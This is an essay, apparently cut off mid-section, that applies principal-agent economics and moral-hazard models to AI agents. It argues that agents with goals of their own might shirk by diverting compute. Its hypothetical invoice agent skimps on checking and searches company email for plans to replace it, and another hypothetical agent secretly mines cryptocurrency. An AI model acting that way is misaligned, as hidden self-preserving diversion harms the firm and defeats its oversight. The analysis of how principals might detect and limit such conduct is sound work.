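# Opportunity cost rather than effort cost: how AI agents with goals of their own would shirk

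## The shirking problem and why AI agents change it

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as a chief executive does for shareholders, a doctor for patients, or an employee for an employer. The principal-agent problem is how to get the agent to do what the principal wants when the two want different things. Its best-known branch is moral hazard, which arises when the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), in *Agency Theory*, trace moral hazard to three conditions: the agent knows more about its own actions than the principal does, the two value actions or outcomes differently, and no contract can specify and enforce everything the agent ought to do. Under those conditions, an employee can do less than the job requires and get away with it.

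Economic models usually assume that people shirk because work is unpleasant. That reason fits AI agents badly. An AI agent here means an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps on a principal's behalf, and it need not find anything unpleasant. A firm that replaces its staff with AI agents could still face shirking, however, if those agents can have goals of their own, meaning ends that their principal did not set and would not endorse. Whatever such an agent spends on the principal's work, it cannot spend on those ends. Economists call this loss an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. It could make an agent shirk even if the agent never tires and has no wish to rest.

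### An accounts department staffed by AI agents

Suppose a wholesaler hands its accounts department over to AI agents. One agent matches supplier invoices against purchase orders and delivery notes. Another reconciles the bank statements with the ledger, another chases customers who pay late, and another runs the month-end close, which finalizes the company's books for the month. A finance director sets their tasks and approves large payments on behalf of the firm, which is the principal.

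Some firms have already handed part of their accounting work to AI. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Grunt Work Out of Pamarco’s Close* cites a Microsoft case study in which Pamarco, which makes components for printing and packaging machines, automated about 40% of its month-end close tasks across seven legal entities. Microsoft sells such software, so the figure comes from an interested party. Pamarco's agents check every hour for outstanding tasks, run those whose prerequisites are complete and email the results, while employees handle exceptions and approvals. Garner Health has nearly 750 employees, four of them in accounting. Its finance chief told CFO Upside, for *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, that work from bank reconciliations to the monthly close runs through Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

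The wholesaler's finance director sees that the month-end close arrives on the third working day, that the balances agree, and that a short list of exceptions comes with it. She does not see whether the invoice agent compared every line of every invoice or only the totals, and in most months both methods would produce the same ledger. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give reasons why an agent's work is hard to observe. An agent works from a context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and the contents stay private unless the agent shares them. Engineers can read out a model's parameters but struggle to say what computation those parameters carry out. When an agent explains a decision, it has typically composed the explanation after the fact. The firm could log every step,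 but a director who read the whole log would more or less be doing the accounts herself.

### The hidden-action model

Economists call the standard model of this situation the hidden-action model. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets it out in a few symbols. The agent picks a level of effort, e, which the principal cannot see. Effort leads to output x = e + ε, where ε stands for luck and measurement error. In the accounts department x might be the value of the overcharges that the invoice agent catches in a month, which depends on how hard it looks (e) and also on how many overcharges the suppliers happened to make (ε). The principal sees only x, so pay can depend only on x. Write it s(x). The two parties then get

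- agent: u(s(x)) − c(e)
- principal: x − s(x)

where u converts pay into utility and c(e) is the cost of effort to the agent. The agent chooses the e that makes its expected utility largest. The principal foresees this and looks for the payment rule that leaves it the most, subject to two constraints: the agent must find the intended effort at least as good as any other, and it must do at least as well under the contract as it could elsewhere.

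The term c(e) gives the agent its reason to hold back, since each extra unit of effort lowers the agent's utility unless higher expected pay makes up for it. The term is usually read as an effort cost, meaning a loss the agent suffers from the work itself. That makes it doubtful for software, because there is no obvious reason why the four-hundredth invoice should be a burden to a program.

A small example shows how much depends on this term. Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine, and their probabilities and payoffs can also describe the month-end close. Suppose a clean close is worth $2,000 to the firm and a flawed one $500. Careful work yields a clean close with probability 2/3, careless work with probability 1/3. Suppose also (this figure is not theirs) that careful work costs the agent the equivalent of $30, that careless work costs it nothing, and that the firm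 cannot pay less than zero. Under a fixed wage, the agent works carelessly because it would bear the $30 and gain nothing, and the close is worth $1,000 on average. A bonus b for a clean close changes the choice when (2/3)b − 30 is at least (1/3)b, that is, when b is at least $90. With a $90 bonus, the firm pays $60 on average and keeps $1,440. If it could watch the agent, it could pay $30 for careful work and keep $1,470. The $30 difference is an agency rent, a gain the agent receives, beyond what it takes to hire it, because the principal cannot fully observe it. If careful work costs the agent nothing, any bonus above zero secures it, and the rent shrinks to nothing.

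The problem gets worse when several agents work on one close. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates Holmström's 1982 result about teams. An agent that receives only a share of what the team produces weighs its private cost of effort against that share of what its effort adds, so it stops well before the point that would be best for the team. An agent with a quarter share, for example, ignores three quarters of the value it adds. This result also depends on the private cost, c(e), because without it even a tiny share would be enough to motivate full effort.

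So it matters whether AI agents have an equivalent of c(e). In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that most humans dislike work and that AI agents do not, since designers can "ostensibly" shape their reward functions to prevent shirking. If that works, firms no longer need monitoring and enforcement, which removes one of the old limits on their size. But Hadfield and Koh also point out that nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimizing, which may make AI agents harder to control than employees.

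An early paper on the hidden-action model, *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom 1979), describes in a footnote an agent whose effort costs it nothing up to some ceiling and infinitely much beyond it. The agent works at the ceiling, and the principal gets the first best, the outcome it could have had by observing everything. This is a fair description of a well-behaved machine. But the result can depend on an assumption in another footnote, that an agent who is indifferent between two actions takes the one the principal prefers. On a fixed wage, an agent whose effort costs it nothing is exactly indifferent about how hard it works, up to the ceiling. If it has even a slight interest in doing something else with its time, it will do that instead.

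The mathematics doesn't require the "something else" to be rest. Holmström warns against taking the word "effort" literally. *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard* (Sinander, 2024) gives the model two defining features: effort is costly, and nobody else can observe it. It also shows that effort is only an index, because the agent cares about how likely each level of output is and what it costs to bring that about. The model doesn't specify where the cost comes from.

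### What an AI agent has to spend

For an AI agent, effort is easiest to picture as the spending of capacity: the compute, attention and actions at the agent's disposal.

Compute is processing power. The invoice agent uses compute when it reruns a doubtful match on a larger model or starts five copies of itself to clear the backlog at the end of the quarter. Attention is reasoning steps and context. To decide whether a supplier may add a fuel surcharge, the agent may have to read a forty-page contract, which takes up room in its context window that it could have used for delivery notes. Actions are what the agent does outside its own reasoning, such as tool calls, messages and purchases. For example, it might query the bank feed, write to a supplier or release a payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes finance agents with access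 to email, procurement, payment systems and the software in which a company keeps its ledgers and orders, so an agent can have many possible actions.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) treats similar quantities as settings that a principal can fix in advance. Su's "operating point" for an agent covers the size of the model, the depth of its thinking, its memory allowance, its authority over tools, and how thoroughly its work is checked. In Su's cost formula, doubling the depth of thinking doubles the number of tokens (the small chunks of text in which a language model reads and writes), and granting the memory allowance doubles it again. The extra spending can be worthwhile. In an experiment with two models and 60 checkable tasks, allocating these resources task by task raised the success rate on the hardest family of tasks from 0.60 to 1.00, at 4.8 times the cost. An agent that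 quietly withholds such resources from a hard task could therefore do its principal real damage.

Fixing the operating point does not determine how the agent uses it. Su's agent still chooses a hidden effort level between 0 and 1, at a cost that rises with the square of that level. Su explicitly makes no claim that agents have needs, feelings or a subjective utility function, so the cost is a parameter of the agent's policy, and its source is unexplained. Similarly, the finance director can give the invoice agent a budget of ten million tokens a night and see on the bill that it used them all, but it is harder for her to know what it used them for.

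### The argument for diversion

In this sense, an agent shirks whenever it withholds capacity from the principal's task. One form is leisure, where the agent leaves capacity idle because it prefers idleness to work. The invoice agent would check the totals, skip the lines and leave most of its nightly budget unused. The other form is diversion, where the agent uses the principal's capacity for ends the principal has not authorized. If the invoice agent had come to care about staying in service, it might check the totals, skip the lines and spend the rest of the night searching the company's email for plans to replace it. The invoices would be checked equally badly in both cases, but diversion would cost the company more in compute.

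The argument that AI agents would shirk in this way has four premises.

1. The agent has goals that its principal did not set.
2. Its capacity is limited.
3. That capacity can serve those goals.
4. The principal cannot see every use of it.

The conclusion is that the agent shirks by diversion, even if it has no taste for rest.

The shirking problem disappears if any one of these premises fails. An agent with no goals beyond its task is Holmstrom's untiring worker, and the only remaining question is whether its principal described the task properly. If capacity were unlimited, the agent could check every invoice line and still pursue its own ends, so the firm would lose nothing on the invoices. The third premise rules out wishes the agent can't act on. An agent that wished the past were different, for example, couldn't change it with tool calls and would have no reason to save them. And if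 the finance director saw every use of capacity, she could forbid the wrong ones and penalize any breach, an arrangement contract theorists call a forcing contract.

People who work on delegation have not generally expected agents to obey perfectly. The American Restatement of Agency, a summary of agency law quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), explains that a principal's control is incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". AI agents are automatons, or something close to it, and whether they execute commands perfectly is an empirical question. Each of the four premises still needs testing against theory, experiments and recorded incidents.

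Even if all four assumptions hold, they establish that the agent has an incentive to shirk but tell us little about how strong it is. Suppose the agent has K units of capacity, spends e of them on the invoices and uses the remaining K − e for its own goals, which is worth v(K − e) to it. It then maximizes expected utility from pay plus v(K − e). This has no term for unpleasant work, but with each further unit of e the agent gives up whatever that unit would have achieved elsewhere. The pay need not be money. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests replacing the wage with compute, so that an agency rent becomes extra compute the agent can use for its own purposes. If v is nearly flat, because the agent's other goals are weak or a little capacity satisfies them, a small reward for good work will keep almost all its capacity on the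 invoices. An agent may also care about the invoices for their own sake, more than about anything else it could do. How much capacity it diverts depends on what the last unit is worth to it in each use.

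## The cost of working and the cost of what is given up

An invoice clerk who works until eight in the evening may get tired and also miss choir practice. Someone who knows only when she went home can combine both losses into a single number, as the hidden-action model does with its cost of effort, and for many purposes this works well. With an AI agent, the two losses need to be separated, because an agent that never tires can still give up other things it wants to do when it works.

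### Defining the two costs

Suppose an agent has capacity A and uses a of it on its principal's work. An effort cost, c(a), comes from the work itself, so it stays the same whatever else the agent could have done with its capacity. An opportunity cost depends entirely on those other uses. If v(x) is the most the agent can achieve for itself with x units of capacity outside its principal's work, then using a units on that work has an opportunity cost of v(A) − v(A − a), the value the agent loses by having only A − a left for other uses.

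An agent can bear both costs at once. Suppose it gets a benefit B(a) from the work, either as pay or because it cares about the result. It then picks the a that maximizes B(a) − c(a) + v(A − a), and it stops when one more unit of work would add exactly as much as it costs:

B′(a) = c′(a) + v′(A − a)

Here B′, c′ and v′ are the changes in B, c and v from one more unit. The last term is also the shadow price of capacity, the value to the agent of one more unit of capacity.

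We can separate the effort cost from the opportunity cost by considering cases where only one is present. An agent with nothing else to do has a v of zero, so if it still holds back, the work itself must be the reason. When the work is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, there is no effort cost, so an agent that holds back must have a better use for its capacity.

Work can even be enjoyable, which makes the effort cost negative. *The Development and Application of the Disutility of Labor in Marginalist Theory* (Yen, Turnipseed and Borodkin, 2025) describes a graph by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises in which labour is disagreeable at first, becomes pleasant once body and mind have adapted, and later turns disagreeable again. A worker who is enjoying the work may still have a good reason to stop if he would enjoy something else more.

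### The dispute of 1890 to 1894

Economists once argued over whether "cost" means the effort of working or what is given up by working. *From "Tired Muscles" to "Might-Have-Beens"* (Barbieri and Lourenço Filho, 2023) reconstructs the argument from a book and seven articles published between 1890 and 1894. The participants wanted to explain why goods exchange at the prices they do, and they agreed that prices tend towards costs under competition.

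Silas MacVane, a Canadian who taught at Harvard, held that the cost of a good consists of labour and waiting, meaning the delay between doing the work and enjoying its product. He measured labour by the sacrifice it involves rather than the time it takes, so an hour in a coal mine costs more than an hour in a field. He thought markets tend towards a state in which equal sacrifices earn equal rewards.

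The Austrian school economist Eugen Böhm-Bawerk reviewed MacVane's book in April 1890 and objected that it took cost as given. A producer uses up labour, materials and tools, and their value itself needs explaining. His colleague Friedrich Wieser offered an explanation in 1892. Iron, coal and common labour have many uses, so making one thing out of them costs whatever they would have produced if put to good use elsewhere. Wieser also noticed that MacVane's side saw the basic economic conflict as one between people's need to work and their dislike of it, while the Austrians saw it as one between unlimited wants and scarce means.

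MacVane thought Wieser's idea very odd because it placed cost in something that might have happened but didn't, and he could not see how that was a cost to anybody. He replied in 1893 that producers actually feel "tired muscles" and a tedious wait.

David Green answered MacVane in January 1894 in "Pain-Cost and Opportunity-Cost". Barbieri and Lourenço Filho, following the economists Herbert Davenport and Joseph Schumpeter, credit the article with the first use of the term "opportunity cost". Green agreed with MacVane that sacrificed opportunities are always "might-have-beens", but denied that this was a criticism, because they still control prices. A scientist might teach a class for a fee and spend the money on hiring someone to do domestic work, but nobody would suppose that the two of them suffered equally for it. A worker refuses a job at $100 if he can get $200 elsewhere under the same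 conditions. The two jobs are equally hard, so hardship can't be why he refuses.

Green applied the same reasoning to things that don't suffer. A farmer won't use a field as pasture if it would earn more in another use. Land, minerals and capital all have opportunity costs in this sense, and so does a rented server. The farmer bears the field's opportunity cost, and the firm that rents the server bears the server's. An AI agent can bear an opportunity cost itself only if it has goals of its own that another use of its tokens would serve. If it has none, the only opportunity cost of those tokens is the firm's.

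Green thought that opportunity also explained why people go home from work. In a passage that Yen and colleagues quote, he wrote that a labourer stops partly because he is tired and partly because he wants time to enjoy himself. According to EconoSpeak's *Missing* (2008), a post about the history of theories of working hours, he also held that the economic opportunities people sacrifice are easier to measure objectively. The same is true of AI agents, because an engineer can list the other things a model's tools allow it to do, while nobody can measure how much it dislikes a task, if it does.

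Böhm-Bawerk's *The Ultimate Standard of Value* ended the dispute later in 1894 and describes the effort-cost model well in words. A cabinetmaker or locksmith earns five cents a quarter-hour. As he works longer, each five cents is worth a little less to him and each quarter-hour tires him a little more. If he is free to choose his hours, he stops after the thirty-eighth quarter-hour, when five cents just makes up for the strain. He might go on to the forty-second at seven and a half cents, and stop at the thirtieth at two and a half.

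Böhm-Bawerk thought that this was correct but mostly unimportant, because few workers choose their hours. Custom or law sets the working day, and a factory hand can work ten hours or not at all. The strain of the last quarter-hour decides how much work gets done only in special cases, such as artists, authors and people who volunteer for overtime. He also showed that strain does not explain prices. Suppose a coat takes three days of common labour at 80 cents a day and one day of skilled labour at $1.60, and that 80 cents exactly makes up for the strain of a day's work. The skilled day is no more of a strain than the others, so if strain set the price, the coat would cost $3.20. But the wages alone come to $4, and nobody could keep selling the coat for less.

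An AI agent resembles both Böhm-Bawerk's factory hand and the artist. The finance director sets the invoice agent's nightly budget, so the agent, like the factory hand, can't choose to work less. But within that budget it decides what to use its reasoning and tool calls for, a freedom the factory hand did not have.

### Two agents with the same output

Suppose two agents, E and O, each have A units of capacity. Spending a units on their principal's work is worth 3√a to either agent, so each further unit adds less than the one before. E also finds work unpleasant, which subtracts 0.158 for each unit of work. O does not mind work, but it has a private use for its capacity, and that use also has diminishing returns.

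- E maximizes 3√a − 0.158a
- O maximizes 3√a + √(A − a)

One more unit of work adds 3/(2√a) for both E and O. E stops when this falls to 0.158, at about 90 units. Its capacity matters only as a ceiling. O stops when another unit would be worth as much in its private use, so 3/(2√a) = 1/(2√(A − a)). Rearranging gives a = 9(A − a), so O always spends nine tenths of its capacity on the work and one tenth on its private use.

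With 100 units of capacity, both agents work 90. A principal who saw only their output could not tell them apart. Their behaviour separates when the circumstances change:

| Situation | E works | E leaves idle | O works | O diverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 50 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| A = 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| A = 200 | 90 | 110 | 180 | 20 |
| A = 200, O's private use worth twice as much | 90 | 110 | 138 | 62 |
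| A = 200, O's private use worth nothing | 90 | 110 | 200 | 0 |

If the finance director doubled the nightly budget, E would do no more invoices than before and leave more than half of the budget unspent. O would do twice as many and divert twice as much, so by output alone it would be much the better employee. If the budget were cut to 50 units, E would stop shirking, because it would run out of budget before work became more trouble than it was worth, while O would still divert a tenth of the budget.

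Closing off the alternative has no effect on E, because E was not using the capacity it held back, while O goes to full capacity. In practice the test is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because an opportunity cost is the value of the *best* remaining alternative, and an agent that loses one private use may have another. If O fell back on something half as valuable, it would work about 195 units out of 200 and divert the other 5. A small response to a new restriction could therefore mean that the agent had little interest in diverting capacity, or that it had a good second choice.

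The reverse test changes the work and leaves the alternatives alone. If the work were half as unpleasant, E would use all 200 units on it. O would divide its units as before, because the unpleasantness of work was not its reason for holding back.

The agents also differ in how much they want more capacity. At 100 units, E leaves 10 idle, so another unit is worth nothing to it, while O values another unit at 0.158. Wanting more compute isn't evidence of diversion, though, because a completely devoted agent, one that maximized only 3√a, would value another unit at 0.15, almost as much as O does. An agent that asks for a bigger budget is probably not E, but it may just want to do the job better.

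In discussing his locksmith, Böhm-Bawerk noted that a strong, vigorous labourer feels less fatigue and will work longer. Similarly, if the firm replaces an agent with a more powerful model, it may change c(a) as well as A, and then even an agent like E could respond. The test should therefore use more capacity of the same kind, such as a longer token budget for the same model. Raising the reward for good work separates the two agents poorly, since at 100 units both would work more.

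### Whether leisure is just another alternative

Leisure is also something a worker gives up. If the clerk goes home because she wants an evening on the sofa, that evening is her best alternative to working, and her dislike of staying late is an opportunity cost like any other. On this view, effort cost is a form of opportunity cost, and an agent that dislikes work is one that values idleness.

Yen and colleagues report that the philosopher Robert Nozick made a version of this objection in 1977 against Mises, who had treated the unpleasantness of labour as a separate fact about the world. Nozick argued that this assumption is redundant because people's time and energy are scarce anyway. In 2020 the economists Tate Fegley and Karl-Friedrich Israel reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They argued that all consumption requires some leisure, so people who want to enjoy what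 their wages buy will limit their working hours even if they don't mind working. Joseph Salerno replied with hypothetical cases in which labour does not take away any of the worker's leisure. Barbieri and Lourenço Filho themselves remark that, once time counts as scarce, the choice between work and leisure is a choice between alternative uses of time.

Simple algebra shows the same point for the two agents. E's formula, 3√a − 0.158a, equals 3√a + 0.158(A − a) − 0.158A. The last term doesn't depend on a, so it can't affect E's choice, and the rest describes an agent that values every idle unit at 0.158. Similarly, with 100 units of capacity, O's formula equals, up to a constant, 3√a minus a cost of 10 − √(100 − a). This cost starts at zero and rises more and more steeply towards the end of the day, as fatigue would.

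Even tiredness may reflect an opportunity cost. In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban and colleagues (2013) asked why some mental tasks, such as mental arithmetic or watching a display for rare, faint signals, feel like hard work, and why people get worse at them as they go on. They proposed that the mental machinery for these tasks, especially executive function (the processes that plan and direct attention), can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using it for one task means not using it for the next-best one. This differs from the common explanation that such tasks use up a physical resource. Kurzban and colleagues argued that people experience the result of weighing these costs and benefits as a feeling of effort, which pushes them to use the machinery for something else.

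A person doing sums in an empty room can still daydream instead. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated working day, explains that the model treats daydreaming as immediately rewarding and always available. An easy task leaves room for some daydreaming, but a demanding one prevents it and so has a higher opportunity cost. If the reward for the task is fixed, the balance between reward and opportunity cost gets worse the longer the person works, and the model predicts that they will withdraw effort.

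In *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* (2013), Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick called the emphasis on opportunity costs problematic and preferred a simpler view, that exerting mental control is costly in itself, which amounts to an effort cost. Another commentary, *The economics of cognitive effort* (2013), warned that some of the opportunity cost model's predictions may be untestable unless researchers measure how much people will give up to avoid effort, as they already do with risk and delay. The warning seems fair, because if daydreaming is always available, someone defending the model can always name an alternative after the fact.

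*Too hard, too easy, or just right?* (Embrey, Mason and Newell, 2024) notes that people typically avoid mental effort when all else is equal, and sometimes give up money or time to do so. But people also get bored when they can't engage their minds, so they don't always want to be idle. *When do we experience effort?* rejects all theories that treat the feeling of effort as a signal of cost. It also notes that such a signal could reflect direct costs, such as bodily damage or the use of metabolic resources, as well as missed opportunities.

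An AI agent with a better use for its capacity has a reason to withhold it from its principal, whether Kurzban and colleagues or Kool and Botvinick are right. If Kurzban and colleagues are right, human tiredness is one way of tracking opportunity costs, and an agent could track them without feeling anything. Kool and Botvinick's account, if correct, gives people an additional reason to hold back, which software may well lack.

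The algebra weakens the distinction less than it seems to, because a given effort-cost formula matches O's behaviour at only one capacity level. When capacity rises from 100 units to 200, the matching formula changes from 10 − √(100 − a) to about 14.14 − √(200 − a). The cost of the ninetieth unit of work falls from 0.158 to 0.048, less than a third of what it was, only because the agent has more capacity left over. By definition, an effort cost does not fall when the agent is given more capacity.

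E is easier to imitate, because an agent that valued each idle unit at exactly 0.158, however many it already had, would match E at every capacity level. An agent that diverted its capacity could do the same. Suppose O used its diverted capacity to mine cryptocurrency and earned a constant 0.158 per unit. Given 200 units, it would work 90 and divert 110, and a principal who saw only the output would mistake it for E. Doubling the budget is therefore not enough by itself to tell effort cost from opportunity cost. But if the firm blocked the mining, and the agent had nothing else it wanted to do, it would work all 200 units, while E would still work 90.

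The objection succeeds in one case, when the invoices and idleness are the only two options. Nothing in an agent's behaviour can then show whether it dislikes the invoices or likes being idle, and the choice of words makes no difference. A firm benefits more from knowing whether the agent is giving up something that the firm could find and block. Human "leisure" often includes such things, because labour economists use the word for all time away from paid work, including choir practice as well as sleep. An AI agent that used spare tokens on some equivalent of choir practice would be diverting capacity, but if it left that capacity idle for the sake of idleness, the firm would have nothing to block.

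Training could also give a model a dislike of long work, for instance if its developers reduced its reward for every extra step. This dislike would be an effort cost, and the firm could not remove it by closing off the model's alternatives.

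## Economic models in which agents divert instead of resting

Economists were writing about diversion in the 1970s, around the time the hidden-action model took its standard form. In these early models, managers spend the firm's money on things they like, and the results don't depend on whether they find work unpleasant.

### Perquisites

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, begin with a manager who owns his whole company. He spends some of its money on his own enjoyment, such as a handsome office, gifts to charity, supplies bought from friends or "a larger than optimal computer to play with". He bears the full cost, so he stops when spending another dollar this way is worth no more to him than keeping it. If he sells 5% of the shares, each dollar he spends this way costs him only 95 cents, because the new shareholders pay the rest, so he spends a little more. In general,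 a manager who keeps a share α of the company bears a fraction α of each dollar spent.

Suppose that perquisites costing F thousand dollars are worth 20√F thousand dollars to a manager who owns a fraction α of the company (these figures are not Jensen and Meckling's). He maximizes 20√F − αF and stops at F = 100/α². As sole owner he spends $100,000. With half the shares he spends $400,000, and with a tenth of them $10 million. A manager with no shares has no such reason to stop. The wholesaler's invoice agent is in that position because it owns no part of the company whose tokens it spends.

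In practice, perquisites rarely use up all of a company's value, partly because a manager can get only so much enjoyment from a nicer office. Jensen and Meckling build this into their model by assuming that the manager cannot turn perquisites into general purchasing power at a constant price. In a footnote, they add that if he could steal cash or goods without diminishing returns, only the fence's commission would reduce the value of what he stole. Compute is more like cash than office furnishings, because an agent can use it for so many purposes.

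Outside investors expect the extra spending and offer less for the shares, so the manager who sells them bears the whole fall in the company's value. The invoice agent sold no shares, so the wholesaler bears the loss.

Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict probably came from managers who stop looking for profitable new ventures, sometimes because learning about a new technology is too much trouble, rather than from perquisites. Their paper therefore contains both kinds of cost, and puts more weight on effort for human managers.

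### How much pay offsets a private benefit

A private benefit is a gain from a decision that goes to the agent but not the principal. In *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector*, Holmstrom and Tirole (1997) model an entrepreneur who borrows money for a project that returns a fixed sum if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If he runs it diligently, it succeeds with probability pH. He can also secretly choose a worse version, which succeeds with a lower probability, pL, but gives him a private benefit B. The model has no separate term for effort, and Holmstrom and Tirole note that B can equally stand for the opportunity cost of being diligent.

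Suppose the entrepreneur receives R if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. He will choose the good version if

pH·R ≥ pL·R + B

Moving the R terms to one side gives

R ≥ B/(pH − pL)

The payment has to rise with the private benefit. It also has to rise when the two versions have similar chances of success, because success is then poor evidence of diligence.

The month-end close from the first section fits this formula, with pH = 2/3 and pL = 1/3. Suppose careful work is no burden to the agent, but careless work frees capacity it can use for its own goals, which is worth the equivalent of $30 to it. The firm then needs a bonus of $30/(1/3) = $90, or $60 on average, the same as when careful work cost the agent $30 in effort.

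If careful work is a burden, a firm that could watch everything the agent did would still have to pay it $30 to compensate for the burden. If the agent is only giving up a private use, the same firm could forbid that use, pay nothing and keep the full $1,500, provided the agent had no better offer. Hidden behaviour therefore costs the firm $60 a close under diversion and $30 under effort cost.

If B is large enough, the firm does better to tolerate the diversion. Careful work adds $500 to the average value of a close, and the bonus costs twice B on average, so paying for diligence makes sense only while B is below $250. If B were $300, the bonus would be $900, and the firm would keep an average of $900 after bonuses, less than the $1,000 it would get from careless work. The diversion would still be wasteful, because the firm would lose $500 of value and the agent would gain only $300.

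Monitoring can also reduce the temptation to divert. In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, a bank can inspect the entrepreneur and rule out the version of the project with the large private benefit, which leaves him tempted only by a smaller one, b. They describe loan covenants, such as a minimum cash balance, as attempts to reduce the opportunity cost of diligence. If the wholesaler reduced its agent's private benefit from $30 to $10 by cutting off access to the company's email, the bonus would fall to $30 and the average payment to $20.

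But checking also has a cost, and others may be unable to see whether the monitor did it. If the check costs the monitor c, the monitor needs a share in success of at least c/(pH − pL), by the same reasoning as before. In the example, this share averages 2c. A monitor who has to be motivated this way is therefore worth hiring only if c is below $20 a close, compared with up to $40 for a trustworthy one.

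### Attention as the thing in short supply

Holmstrom and Tirole's entrepreneur chooses once between whole projects, whereas an agent with a token budget makes many small choices. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) contains the best-known model of that situation. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employees earn fixed wages when people respond strongly to incentive pay. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, some of them hard to measure, and that pay for one task draws attention away from the others.

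The agent divides its attention among tasks in amounts t₁, t₂, … and bears a private cost C(t₁ + t₂ + …) that depends only on the total. Giving more attention to one task raises the marginal cost of attention to every other task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that the agent enjoys working, or at least doesn't mind it, up to some total amount, and needs incentives only to go beyond it. An agent on a fixed wage therefore still does some work. Up to that amount, the agent is also indifferent about how it divides its attention, so it is willing to follow the principal's wishes. This assumption is as fragile as the similar one about ties in Holmstrom's 1979 footnote.

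Pay in the model is a fixed sum plus a commission α on measured performance. Performance equals attention plus random error with variance σ², and the agent's position is worth

expected pay − C(total attention) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is the amount a risk-averse agent would give up to remove the uncertainty in its pay, and r measures its risk aversion. Strong incentives are costly when measurement is poor, because they make the agent's pay depend heavily on luck.

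Besides costing money, commissions can draw an agent away from work that isn't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a building contractor who can finish on time, which the homeowner can measure, and can also be courteous and attend to detail, which she can't. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would make the contractor put all his attention into finishing on time. This holds even if he is indifferent to risk. The wholesaler would make the same mistake if it rewarded its invoice agent for each invoice cleared, since the agent could clear invoices fastest by not reading the lines.

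The firm may be able to divide the work differently. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who splits many small tasks between two identical agents does best to give one agent the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other agent the rest. The first agent gets stronger incentives and more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom call this a first pass and say their model exaggerates how freely a firm can regroup tasks. For instance, a firm would find it hard to make one agent responsible for checking an invoice quickly and another for checking it carefully.

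### When to restrict private tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom then add tasks that benefit only the agent. They assume that an employer can ban such a task more easily than limit the time spent on it. For example, an employer can forbid personal telephone calls but would struggle to enforce a limit of 2% of the working day.

Let t be the attention the agent gives to the firm's task, which is worth p per unit to the firm. The agent can also spend an amount tk on private task k, which is worth vk(tk) to it, with each further unit adding less than the one before. Given the private tasks that the firm permits, the agent maximizes

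αt + Σvk(tk) − C(t + Σtk)

It goes on until another unit of attention is worth the same everywhere:

α = C′(t + Σtk) and α = vk′(tk)

The first condition determines the agent's total attention, and the second determines how much of it goes to each private task. Neither depends on which other private tasks the firm allows. If the firm allows one more, the agent's total attention therefore stays the same, and all the attention it gives the new task is taken from the firm's work.

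An employee who can do agreeable things at work will accept a lower fixed wage, so when the firm permits a private task it gains vk(tk) as well as losing p·tk. Rather than ban all private tasks, the firm should permit those for which vk(tk) is larger than p·tk, that is, those where the average value of a unit spent on the task exceeds what the unit would have earned for the firm.

Suppose a unit of attention is worth $1 to the firm and the commission is 60 cents. One private task is worth 2√x dollars to the agent when it spends x units there, and another is worth x^0.9 dollars. (The numbers are again an illustration.)

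| Private task | Units the agent spends | Worth to the agent | Cost to the firm | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√x | 2.8 | $3.33 | $2.78 | Permit |
| x^0.9 | 57.7 | $38.44 | $57.67 | Ban |

The firm should ban the task that the agent values more than ten times as much, because in this example that task's returns hardly diminish. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point with a diagram in which the firm excludes the private task that is more valuable at every level of attention, because the agent would give it too much attention. When a private task is worth a constant times x to the power g, its average value to the agent is α/g, so the firm should permit it only if the commission α is greater than g·p. The firm should therefore permit the first task once the commission exceeds 50 cents, and the second only above 90 cents. The problem is harder when an agent's private goal can absorb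 almost unlimited compute.

A higher commission makes more private tasks acceptable, since the agent spends less on each of them. The best commission is

α = p / [1 + rσ²/(dt/dα)]

where dt/dα is the extra attention that the firm's task receives when the commission rises a little. If the firm can measure performance perfectly, σ² is zero, α equals p, and the agent should be free to do whatever it likes, because it bears the full cost of neglecting the firm. As measurement gets worse, the commission falls and the list of permitted tasks gets shorter. Some private tasks that would be worth allowing under perfect measurement end up on the banned list.

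A firm should restrict outside activities most where its own tasks are hardest to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a firm can safely let a salesperson on commission run a few errands during the day, but not a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. They suggest that rigid bureaucratic rules may be a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well. A principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for competing activities, and the second method doesn't require measuring performance.

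Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with evidence on sales forces in the electronic components industry, collected by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. Many of these firms employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house force was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret this as reflecting that a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling other companies' products. They offer a second explanation, in which a salesperson builds up customers' goodwill and it matters who owns that goodwill. The evidence fits both explanations, so it supports the general approach more than the particular result about private tasks.

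### When pay changes what the agent does elsewhere

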